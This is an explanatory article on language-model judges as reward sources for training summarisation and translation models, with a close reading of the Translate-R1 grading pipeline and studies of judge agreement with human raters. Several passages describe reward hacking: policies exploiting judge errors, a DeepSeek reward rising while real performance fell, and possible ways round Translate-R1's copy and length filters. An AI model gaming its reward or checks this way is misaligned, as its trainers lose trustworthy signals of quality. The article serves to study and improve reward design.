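# Language models as graders of summaries and translations in reinforcement learning: how reliable they are, and what simple filters add

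## How a language model's score becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, on its own attempts at a task. The model writes an output, some procedure turns the output into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers usually apply the method after the model has learned to write from a very large body of text, to improve it at particular tasks such as solving equations, programming, summarising articles or translating.

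For some of these tasks, a short program can compute the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual method for mathematics and code. In mathematics, the policy has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a rule can compare it with the known answer. In programming, a compiler runs the policy's code against test cases. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the company uses rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation.

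A rule can check a sum against its one right answer, but it can't check a summary this way, because an article has many good summaries that may share hardly a sentence. A bad summary can also differ from a good one by a single wrong name. The same is true of translations. Many exam questions also lack a single answer that a rule can check. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their data had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, and only 45.4% of questions drawn from many subjects did. When a rule can't score the output, developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to score it.

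### From word overlap to judges

Before researchers used language models as judges, they scored outputs by counting the words and short word sequences shared with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. BLEU does this for translations and ROUGE for summaries. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) used one version of ROUGE as the training reward. This raised another version, ROUGE-1, from 38.30 to 41.16 on a collection of news articles, but human raters, five for each of 100 articles, put readability at 4.18 out of 10, down from 6.76 before this training. One of the trained model's summaries scored 50 on ROUGE-1 despite ending in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps." *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) replaced the word count with a reward learned from human ratings. The resulting summaries scored lower on ROUGE than most systems of the time,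 but people rated them at 2.52 on average, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two rivals. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with current models when they compared a summariser that learned from a judge with one that learned from ROUGE. The first won 99.17% of the time. That margin probably overstates the judge's advantage, since another language model, GPT-4o, picked the winners and the winning summaries were nearly five times as long.

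Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that an output scored by word overlap must resemble the reference answer to do well, even though a different wording may be just as good. A language model can recognise a paraphrase. It can also follow instructions about what to look for, so the same technique can be used for summaries, translations and medical advice with little more than a change of prompt.

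### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and still used it in its 2026 models. One training step works as follows.

1. The algorithm picks a prompt, for instance a news article with an instruction to summarise it.
2. The policy writes several outputs for that prompt. They differ because the policy draws each next word partly at random. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 outputs per question and 32 questions per step, 512 outputs in all.
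3. The judge reads each output and returns a score.
4. The algorithm compares each score with the others in the same group and computes an advantage, which is positive for outputs above the group's average and negative for those below.
5. It then updates the policy, so that outputs with positive advantages become more probable and outputs with negative advantages less so.

Training repeats this thousands of times; the first of DeepSeek's R1 models went through 10,400 steps. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

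$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean.

A judge might score eight summaries of one article, giving each a 1 if it is acceptable and a 0 if it is not. If the judge accepts only one, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the accepted summary has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If it accepts four, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the accepted summaries get an advantage of 1 and the rejected ones get −1.

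| Accepted, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success therefore gets a much larger advantage than one success among many. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among the method's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. If the judge mistakenly accepts one bad summary of an article and rejects all the others, the bad summary receives the full advantage of 2.65.

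The figures above depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. They use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences from the mean by the number of outputs, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by one less than that number, which would lower 2.65 to 2.47 and 1.0 to 0.94. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. The training runs in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. That would give the lone accepted summary 0.875 and each of four accepted summaries 0.5, a much smaller gap than between 2.65 and 1.0.

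If the judge gives all eight summaries the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator or setting the advantages to zero, but either way the policy learns nothing from the group. Such ties can waste most of a training run. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that with sparse rewards only about 6.5% of groups produced a meaningful update. Finer scores help because eight outputs seldom tie on a scale of 0 to 100.

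When the judge gives graded scores, adding the same amount to every score in a group changes no advantage, and neither does doubling every score. A judge that gives every summary ten points too many therefore does no harm, but one that gives ten extra points only to the longest summary changes what the policy learns. The judge has to get the differences between outputs for the same prompt right, because GRPO uses only those differences.

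The training algorithm limits how quickly the policy changes. It divides the probability that the policy now gives to an output by the probability it gave when it wrote the output. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, the algorithm gives no further credit for that output. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the policy. Both measures slow the policy's change whether the reward was deserved or mistaken.

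Standard GRPO gives every word of an output the same advantage, so a summary with nine accurate sentences and one invented fact becomes more or less likely as a whole. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on this by working out how much each word contributed to the judge's verdict and dividing the reward accordingly, but most systems still use one advantage for the whole output.

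### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge scores one output at a time. For example, one of the methods compared in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) prompts a model for a rating from 1 to 10 and rescales it to between 0 and 1. A more detailed version gives the judge a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and adds up the weights of the criteria the output meets. The reward can also reflect the judge's confidence. Su and colleagues have a model answer 0 or 1 and take the probability it gave to that answer. If the answer is 1, the reward is that probability; if the answer is 0, the reward is one minus that probability. The reward is therefore lower for a hesitant 1 than for a confident one, and close to zero for a confident 0.

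Other judges compare two outputs and pick the better one. Ou and colleagues prefer this method because, they say, it is widely recognised that both people and language models find it easier to compare two texts than to place one on a scale. In their method, the policy writes four outputs, the judge compares every pair, and each output's share of wins becomes its reward. This takes more calls to the judge than scoring each output separately. Four outputs make six pairs, which at four judgments per pair means 24 calls instead of four. Sixteen outputs would need 480. Half of the calls present the pair in reverse order, because judges tend to favour a text for its position in the prompt. Comparing each output with one fixed text takes fewer calls. The judge in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) does this, returning −1, 0 or 1 if the output is worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer.

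Either design can include a reference answer for the judge or leave it out. With a reference, the judge's task is closer to matching two texts. Without one, the judge must work out what a good answer would contain, and Wolfe notes that judges do badly on questions they could not answer themselves. But a reference is only one good answer among many, and a judge that relies on it too heavily will penalise good answers that differ from it, as ROUGE does. Ou and colleagues also complain that data for open-ended tasks often come with low-quality references or none. Developers of translation and summarisation models still use references. The judges in *Translate-R1* (2026) score both translations and summaries against a reference answer, after simple checks on the summaries for copied sentences and excessive length. *Mending the Holes* (2026), which uses its judge to evaluate translation models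 after training, adds a human translation to the prompt to make the scores more accurate.

Judges also differ in how their standard is set. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions, and developers can change its standard by editing them. A reward model learns its standard from examples, typically pairs of outputs with a label for the better one, and returns only a number. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* on 66,000 such pairs, labeled by another of its language models. Translation researchers have long used similar metrics trained on human ratings of translations. Some of these, called quality estimation models, need only the source text and the translation.

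The distinction between prompted and trained judges has become less clear. Su and colleagues found that policies scored 62.7% on their mathematics test when trained with a prompted judge of 72 billion parameters, and 58.8% with one of 7 billion. They then trained the smaller model on 160,000 verdicts from the larger one. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using reward models that return only a number for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself now judges outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing.

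### Judge errors and reward hacking

A judge that accepts or rejects outputs makes a false positive when it accepts a bad output and a false negative when it rejects a good one. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. "Good" and "bad" refer to true quality, the standard the trainers care about, which in practice usually means the verdict of careful human readers. If a judge gives graded scores, the researcher must first pick a score above which an output counts as accepted.

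Even a judge with low error rates can give a large share of its rewards to bad outputs. Suppose a policy early in training writes 100 summaries, of which 20 are good, and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good summaries and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. It accepts 18 of the good summaries and 8 of the 80 bad ones, so nearly a third of the summaries it accepts are bad.

How much the judge's errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning down, because they don't consistently reward any particular habit. But if the judge overrates summaries that sound confident, those summaries repeatedly score above their group's average, and the policy writes more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking: the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the scoring while true quality stalls or falls. It requires no intent, despite the name, because training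 reinforces whatever scored well. The ROUGE summariser of 2017 is an early case.

DeepSeek had this problem with its helpfulness reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward kept rising during training while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. In response, the company used rewards from human-preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage. It also named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

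The reward curve alone would not have shown this, because a policy trained against a judge will almost always raise that judge's score, whether or not its outputs improve. To tell whether they have improved, researchers need a measurement that was not used in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* used two other language models as judges and did not show them the training rubric. This is a sensible precaution and much cheaper than using human readers, but it fails if the new judges share the original judge's weaknesses.

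### Measuring agreement

The usual way to find out how reliable a judge is, before or after training, is to have it and a group of people rate the same outputs and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can badly mislead. Suppose two raters each accept 90% of outputs and pay no attention to what they read. They will both accept 81% of the outputs (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and so agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

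$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two raters who each accept 90% of outputs would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is barely better than chance. If each rater accepted only half of the outputs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A judge that accepts everything would agree on 90% of outputs with a rater who accepts 90% of them, but its kappa would be zero.

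Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to graded scales and to missing data. Again, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the outputs. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

It also matters which raters a high agreement figure compares. Su and colleagues report a kappa above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for questions from many subjects, but both raters were language models, which can make the same mistakes. The questions also had definite answers, which the judges could see. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares its judge with labels produced by other models, and acknowledges that the judge had not been validated against the preferences of people who speak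 Indian languages.

Researchers measure agreement between the judge and human raters at two levels. At system level, they average each system's scores over many outputs and check whether the judge and the raters prefer the same system. At segment level, they compare scores for individual outputs. Averaging cancels many errors, so a judge can rank systems well while making frequent mistakes on single texts. GRPO doesn't benefit from that averaging, because it needs the judge to distinguish between several outputs that one policy wrote for the same prompt, which often differ only slightly. Even segment-level agreement can overstate the judge's ability to do this if it partly reflects how hard each source text is to translate or summarise.

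## One published grading pipeline, step by step

*Translate-R1*, by researchers at Amazon, covers its judge in more detail than some technical reports, which describe theirs in a sentence or two. It gives the judge's prompts, the filters that run before the judge and the formulas that turn the judge's verdicts into rewards, so a reader can follow a summary or translation from the policy to its final score.

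The project mainly studies tool use. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to decide when to call a translation tool before answering. The training covered 22 natural languages, from English and Chinese to Bambara and Ewe, and five tasks: mathematics, multiple-choice questions, summarisation, translation, and writing a text that contains given keywords and obeys given constraints. Programs score the first two tasks. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, judges the summaries and translations, which make up about 29,000 of the 273,000 training examples, and supplies part of the score for the fifth task. The training algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), is closely related to GRPO and also compares the outputs for one prompt with each other, here eight at a time.

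### Scoring a summary

In *Translate-R1*, the policy has to summarise a news article in exactly one sentence, in the article's language. The articles and their reference summaries come from XL-Sum, a multilingual news collection. Scoring then takes four steps.

1. A program checks how many of the output's sentences also stand in the article. If more than half do, the reward is 0 and the judge never sees the output.
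2. The program divides the output's length by the reference's length to get a ratio, r. If r is above 2, it computes a multiplier that shrinks as the output gets longer.
3. The judge applies three gates. The output must have the same main topic as the reference, contain no invented facts, and be a condensed text instead of a copy. One failure makes the reward 0.
4. If the output passes, the judge rates how well it covers the key details, from 0 to 4.

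With c for the coverage score, the reward is

$$R = \frac{c}{4} \times m(r), \qquad m(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le 2 \\ e^{-0.5(r-2)} & \text{if } r > 2 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the reference has 20 words and the policy writes 60, so r is 3. If the judge scores the output 3 for coverage, the reward is 0.75 × 0.607, or 0.455. An output with the same details in 40 words or fewer would get 0.75. A sentence copied from the article gets 0, even if it summarizes the article well.

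| Length, as a multiple of the reference | Multiplier | Reward at coverage 3 | Reward at coverage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.607 | 0.455 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
| 6 | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.135 |

The length rule is lenient near its threshold. Summaries up to twice the reference's length receive no penalty. A summary with full coverage still outscores an unpenalized one with coverage 3 until it reaches about 2.58 times the reference's length, where the multiplier falls to 0.75. Similarly, a summary with coverage 2 outscores an unpenalized one with coverage 1 until it reaches about 3.39 times the reference's length. A policy that can add details more easily than it can compress them therefore has an incentive to write sentences at least twice as long as the reference.

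The penalty also works only when the eight outputs differ in length. If all of them are three times as long as the reference, the multiplier lowers every score by the same factor, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that factor. This should be rare early in training, when lengths vary, but it could matter if the policy converged on one excessive length.

The copy rule has a different weakness. A one-sentence output is either wholly copied or not copied at all, so the threshold of one half never separates mild copying from heavy copying. *Translate-R1* calls the rule a "verbatim gate", which suggests that the program looks for exact matches. If so, changing a word or two in the article's opening sentence would be enough to get past it. The judge's third gate might still catch the result, but any single sentence is much shorter than the article and so looks condensed. An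 output with one copied sentence and one new one would also pass, because the rule applies only when more than half is copied. The published reward doesn't count sentences, so there is no separate penalty for breaking the one-sentence instruction.

These are inferences from the published rules, and the paper gives no examples of summaries that evaded them. A near-copy of a news story's opening sentence isn't always a bad summary. The rule does penalise the simplest form of copying.

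*Translate-R1* states that the judge evaluates each response against the reference answer, but the printed prompt does not show which texts go into it. If the judge applies the gate for invented facts using only the reference, which is usually a single sentence, it can't tell an invented detail from a true one that the reference leaves out. It would have to reject some accurate summaries or accept some false ones. The gate makes more sense if the prompt includes the article, but the judge then has to read a long text in a language it may know poorly.

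### Scoring a translation

The translation reward is simpler. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy, meaning that the translation preserves the meaning of the original, and 0, 1 or 2 for completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{completeness}}{4}$$

A translation with 2 points for accuracy and 1 for completeness gets a reward of 0.75. No program checks the output before grading, and neither criterion covers fluency, so a clumsy translation that keeps all the content could get the full reward.

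The rubric also doesn't require the output to be in the right language. This is surprising because the judge for the keyword-writing task in *Translate-R1* does check the language. It gives 0 points for English, 1 for a mixture and 2 for the target language, and a 0 sets the whole reward to zero. In the translation task, an English sentence returned unchanged preserves all of the meaning and omits nothing, so it would qualify for full marks if the rubric were applied literally. A judge given a Hausa reference would probably mark the English sentence down anyway, but the instructions don't tell it to. The summary rubric has the same gap, even though the policy has to summarise in the article's language.

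A subtler error than returning the source unchanged may be more likely. The researchers report that when the 122-billion-parameter model translates into some low-resource languages (those with little training text), it slips into a related language with more speakers. They kept only languages in which they measured a translation accuracy above 98%. But a model that confuses two related languages when writing may also confuse them when judging, and the pipeline has no separate check for this.

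The rubric allows only five rewards: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When all eight outputs in a group get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Such ties were probably common in high-resource languages, where the average reward was close to 0.9 by the end of training.

The judge's scores also affect the penalty for using the tool. The main method in *Translate-R1* penalizes tool calls once at least six of a group's eight outputs are correct without the tool. It counts any output with a reward above zero as correct, so a translation that earns one point out of four counts as much as a perfect one. A judge that mistakenly gives bad translations a point would therefore reward them slightly and also discourage the policy from calling the tool that could have improved them.

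### The purpose of the filters

*Translate-R1* justifies the copy and length rules as a way to avoid wasting the judge's computing time on summaries that are clearly wrong, although the rules also look like defences against reward hacking.

Only the copy rule can avoid a call to the judge. The length rule multiplies the judge's score, so the judge must score every output the rule applies to, even one that is ten times as long as the reference and has a multiplier of 0.018. The length rule's only effect is to lower the reward for long summaries.

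The copy rule can't save many judge calls either. It applies only to summaries, and if the mix of prompts in training follows the mix in the data set, summaries are about 12% of the outputs that need a judge. The others are translations and outputs from the keyword-writing task. The rule would remove only some of the calls for summaries. *Translate-R1* does not report how often the rule fired or how many outputs exceeded the length limit. It also has no training run without the filters, so we can't tell from its results whether the filters changed what the policy learned. The evidence on that comes from other projects that added filters after something had gone wrong.

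### Cleaning the training data

Amazon's researchers used a separate set of filters before training began. They built most of the data by translating English material with the 122-billion-parameter model, and then looked for bad translations. A program rejected a translation in any of these cases:

- Its repetition ratio, measured on sequences of ten characters, was above 0.3.
- It was less than 0.2 times or more than 3.0 times as long as the source.
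- Its chrF overlap with the source was above 0.9, a sign that the model had copied the text instead of translating it.

ChrF measures how many short character sequences two texts share. It combines precision, P, the share of sequences in the text under test that also occur in the other text, with recall, R, the share of the other text's sequences that occur in the text under test:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

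The usual version averages P and R over sequences of one to six characters and sets β to 2, which gives recall more weight. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in some software. For example, suppose "night" is scored against the reference "nights" using only two-character sequences. All four sequences in "night" occur in "nights", so P is 1. Four of the five sequences in "nights" occur in "night", so R is 0.8. ChrF is 5 × 0.8 / 4.8, or about 0.83. Because chrF compares characters, a word with a different ending still gets partial credit, which helps in languages with many word forms.

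Translations that passed these filters went through two more checks. First, the researchers translated each one back into English and compared the result with the original using chrF. They required a score of at least 0.4 for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and at least 0.35 for translation examples, where short sentences make the score less stable. A judge then decided whether the original and the back-translation were the same or different. It had to flag errors such as changed numbers or lost information, and ignore rephrasing.

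*Translate-R1* justifies this detour through English on the grounds that language-model judges "cannot reliably verify in low-resource languages". But the training reward depends on the same sort of judgment, because the judge reads Hausa or Somali directly when the policy translates an English sentence into one of those languages.

The reference answer makes the judge's task easier. The translation examples also come in pairs, one into English and one out of it, so the judge reads English output for many of them. The concern is therefore greatest for summaries in low-resource languages and translations into them. Back-translating each output during training would have addressed it, but would have required another call to a large model each time. The chrF test for copied text would have needed no model, and could have caught the policy returning a source sentence untranslated. The researchers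 had already written that test, but the published reward does not use it.

### One model in several roles

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is both the judge and the translation tool that the policy can call. It also wrote the references for many translation examples. The researchers had it translate English sentences from XL-Sum, so the references for translation out of English are machine output.

If the policy passes an English sentence to the tool, the tool may return something very close to the reference, since the same model wrote both. That model is also the judge. An error it makes consistently would appear in both the tool's translation and the reference, so the judge would be unlikely to penalise it. Language models also tend to favour their own outputs when judging. The problem is smaller for translation into English, because the reference is the original English sentence.

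The researchers wanted to study when the policy calls for help, and say they used a strong translator so that translation errors would not obscure the answer. That choice is reasonable for their question, but it makes the translation scores less useful as evidence of translation quality.

### The reported gains

*Translate-R1* reports rewards on held-out examples as percentages of the maximum. In one experiment the policy trained for 100 steps without the tool. In the main experiment it trained for up to 250 steps with the tool and a penalty for unnecessary calls.

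| Task and languages | No tool, before | No tool, after | With tool, before | With tool, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, high-resource | 43.9 | 52.9 | 44.5 | 51.8 |
| Summaries, low-resource | 3.4 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| Translations, high-resource | 60.0 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 89.5 |
| Translations, low-resource | 10.5 | 15.0 | 32.1 | 70.2 |
| Translations, lowest-resource | 14.7 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 53.5 |
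| Translations, invented languages | 3.0 | 7.0 | 44.5 | 55.8 |

All of the scores rose, but they came from the judge the policy had trained against, so the increase is weak evidence that the summaries and translations improved.

The largest gain, in low-resource translation, came mostly from the tool. The score rose by 4.5 points without the tool and by 38.1 with it, by which time the policy was calling the tool about once per translation. In many cases, then, the judge was probably scoring its own translation, passed on by the policy. The researchers attribute the heavy tool use to the large model translating better than the small one. This is very likely true for a language such as Wolof, but the scores that support it come from the large model.

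On summaries in low-resource languages, the policy scored 19.0 after 100 steps without the tool, but only 12.3 in the main experiment, even though that run trained for longer and used the tool heavily. With free use of the tool, it scored 13.9. Noise may explain part of the gap, since the test set had only 250 such summaries. A larger policy, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 6.2 to 39.1 with the tool.

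The invented languages are a rough test of the judge. The researchers made two by replacing every English word with nonsense syllables, and kept the reference answers in English. Without the tool, the policy could do little more than guess, and the judge gave it only 3.0% of the maximum score. This suggests that the judge seldom rewards plainly wrong translations when it has an English reference. It is weaker evidence of how the judge handles fluent translations with one serious error, or output in a language it reads poorly.

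When the policy uses the tool, the judge may instead have rejected some good answers on the same examples. For the invented languages, the tool is a lookup program that returns perfect translations, yet the 4-billion-parameter policy scored only 55.8. The larger policy scored 67.2 while using 99% of its allowed calls. The policies may also have miscopied the nonsense words into the tool or spoiled the translations afterwards. The paper does not explain the low scores, and the cause can't be determined from the scores alone.

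Amazon's researchers acknowledge that the judge's scores vary more than exact-match rewards do, and that this contributed to smaller and noisier gains on summaries and translations. *Translate-R1* does not examine the more serious kind of error, a consistent preference that a policy could learn to exploit.

It also has no human evaluation of the policy's outputs. Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, checked the evaluation data in low-resource languages and judged 98.4% of the examples to be sound, which the researchers say agreed closely with their own spot-checks. But that audit covered only the questions and reference answers. Nobody compared the judge's scores for the outputs with the opinions of people who speak the languages.

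### Other recipes from 2025 and 2026

Developers commonly give the judge a reference answer, but they add very different rules. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage of training on more than 20 tasks in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores some of the outputs against a reference. Alibaba's researchers chose this method because strict rules can reject good answers in an unexpected format. Their description doesn't include the judge's prompt or any thresholds.

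*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is more open. Its judge, Qwen3 32B, writes a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10, which is converted to a reward between 0 and 1. The prompt states that the reference may not be the only good answer and that any valid variation can earn full marks. This addresses the risk of penalising good outputs that differ from the reference, but what counts as valid still depends on the judge. The researchers also tried a reward for controlling length, but dropped it because it did not improve later test results.

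*RLAR* (2026) gives its judge a candidate, a reference and instructions to adapt the criteria to the task, including translation and summarisation. It applies no length penalty during training, on the grounds that length does not consistently track performance. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does penalise length. In training, a judge compares each output with a reference response written by another model, and the reward is 1 if the judge prefers the output and −1 if it doesn't. An output that is too long gets −1 regardless of the judge's verdict. The limit is 60% above the reference's length for references of up to 150 units of length, and falls gradually to 40% for those of 2,000 or more. A summary 1.8 times as long as its reference would therefore get −1 under this rule but no length penalty in *Translate-R1*.

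A length rule doesn't always need a reference. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, compares outputs in pairs and adjusts each output's reward for its length relative to the rest of the group. The shortest outputs can earn a further bonus only if their quality score is near the top of the group, so that the policy doesn't learn to write short, poor answers. NVIDIA's researchers report that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. Amazon's researchers adapted this method to tool calls, but for summaries they kept a fixed ratio between the length of the output and that of the reference.

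The closest match to Amazon's pair of summary filters comes from a project without a judge. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) scores simplified sentences with SARI, a word-overlap measure. It subtracts 0.5 (on a scale of 0 to 1) if the output is identical to the source, unless the reference is identical too, since some sentences need no simplifying. A multiplier lowers the reward if the output is more than five words longer than the reference. The stated purpose here is to stop the policy from learning to copy or to write too much.

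*HOMURA* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the language check missing from the Amazon pipeline. The team trained a model to translate Chinese video subtitles within a syllable limit, without reference translations. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3, gives a pass or fail for grammar, readability and consistent use of one language. DeepSeek-V3 also translates each output back into Chinese, and a program measures how close the result is in meaning to the original. This back-translation check is part of the reward, whereas Amazon's researchers used back-translation only to clean their data.

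## Agreement with human annotators on translation

Researchers who evaluate translation systems regularly check judges against human ratings, usually using existing ones, but Amazon's researchers did not do this with their judge. Much of the data comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers collect human ratings of competing systems. WMT23 and WMT25 are its 2023 and 2025 editions.

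### How annotators rate a translation

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), one of the two rating schemes WMT uses, an annotator marks every error in the translation and gives it a category, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. An error is major if it could mislead the reader about the meaning, and minor if it is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. The scoring formula usually deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors loses 7 points.

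In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method, the annotator marks errors as major or minor, without categories, and then chooses a score from 0 to 100. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the annotator guidelines described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. In their example, an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" is mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and gets 25.

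Two annotators with the same overall opinion of a long translation can end up with very different MQM scores if one of them marks every awkward phrase. Under ESA they can still choose similar scores, so annotators tend to agree more than under MQM.

### Apple's test of four models

The widest recent comparison comes from Apple. In October 2026, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested four models on three collections of rated translations:

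- WMT23 data for English to German and Chinese to English, with three independent rounds of MQM annotation;
- Apple's own collection of web texts in 70 language pairs, with two rounds of MQM annotation by professionals;
- WMT25 data for 14 language pairs, with two rounds of ESA annotation.

The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025, and Qwen3.5-397B, from 2026. Qwen3.5-397B is a larger model from the same family as the judge in *Translate-R1*. Each model received roughly the same guidelines as the annotators, along with the source text and the translation, but no reference translation.

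Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and a leave-one-out comparison. They calculated alpha between two rounds of human annotation, then replaced each round in turn with the model's scores, recalculated alpha, and averaged the two results. If this average is as high as the alpha between the two human rounds, the model agrees with people about as well as another person does.

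By a common rule of thumb, an alpha below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the results, for both people and models, were below this threshold. The few exceptions on Apple's web texts included human agreement on Russian-to-English and Chinese-to-English translations. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

The WMT25 data cover several kinds of text, such as news and social media posts, which gives 44 combinations of language pair and text type. The table shows the number of combinations in which a model agreed with people significantly more, or significantly less, than people agreed with each other. It also shows the corresponding numbers for the 70 language pairs rated with MQM.

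| Model | ESA, more (of 44) | ESA, less (of 44) | MQM, more (of 70) | MQM, less (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 32 | 25 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 28 | 3 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 23 | 10 | 18 |

Under ESA, all four models lost to the human baseline far more often than they beat it. Gemini and GPT-OSS seem much better under MQM, but 20 of Gemini's 25 wins and 19 of GPT-OSS's came from the 32 language pairs that don't include English. Human agreement was lowest on those pairs, which made the baseline easier to beat.

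Alpha is an imperfect measure of how useful a judge would be in training. A judge that scores every translation too high by the same amount gets a lower alpha, although this does no harm in GRPO. A judge can also get a higher alpha just by giving lower scores to translations of difficult texts.

The models agreed least with human annotators on minor errors. Almaghout and colleagues used the F1 score to compare the errors that different raters marked. It runs from 0 (no errors in common) to 1 (all errors in common). On the WMT23 data, rounds of human annotation reached an F1 of 0.33 with each other for minor errors, while the models reached 0.12 to 0.17 with the human rounds. For major errors, the human figure was 0.45 and the models scored between 0.31 and 0.43. This weakness could matter more as training goes on, because once a policy's translations all convey the meaning, they differ mostly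 in minor errors.

Omissions were also difficult to judge. Agreement on the WMT23 data was 0.36 between people, 0.30 for Gemini and between 0.06 and 0.15 for the other three models. Half of the translation reward in *Translate-R1* depends on completeness, although its judge has a reference answer, which makes missing content easier to detect.

On the WMT25 data, F1 for marking overlapping passages was 0.45 between people and 0.30 or 0.31 for the models. These scores depend on how researchers decide whether two marks refer to the same error, and *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) notes that the field has no established method for this. The gap between people and models under one method is therefore more informative than either score alone.

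### The wrong variety of a language

In the Apple study, the models failed most clearly at grading translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing across the Arab world. The ESA instructions say to give 0 to any translation in the wrong language or variety. The annotators did so, and their alpha was above 0.90 for every type of text. The models had the same instruction in their prompt but gave these translations high scores because the text was otherwise accurate. The models' agreement with the annotators was below zero, which is worse than chance.

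Lavie and colleagues found a similar weakness in the WMT25 data using a different method. They called a translation catastrophic if the first annotator gave it less than 10 out of 100. For each judge, they chose the score threshold that best separated these translations from the rest and calculated F1. They did the same with the second annotator's scores.

| Rater (F1, %) | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
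|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 |
| Metric that reads only the source text | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

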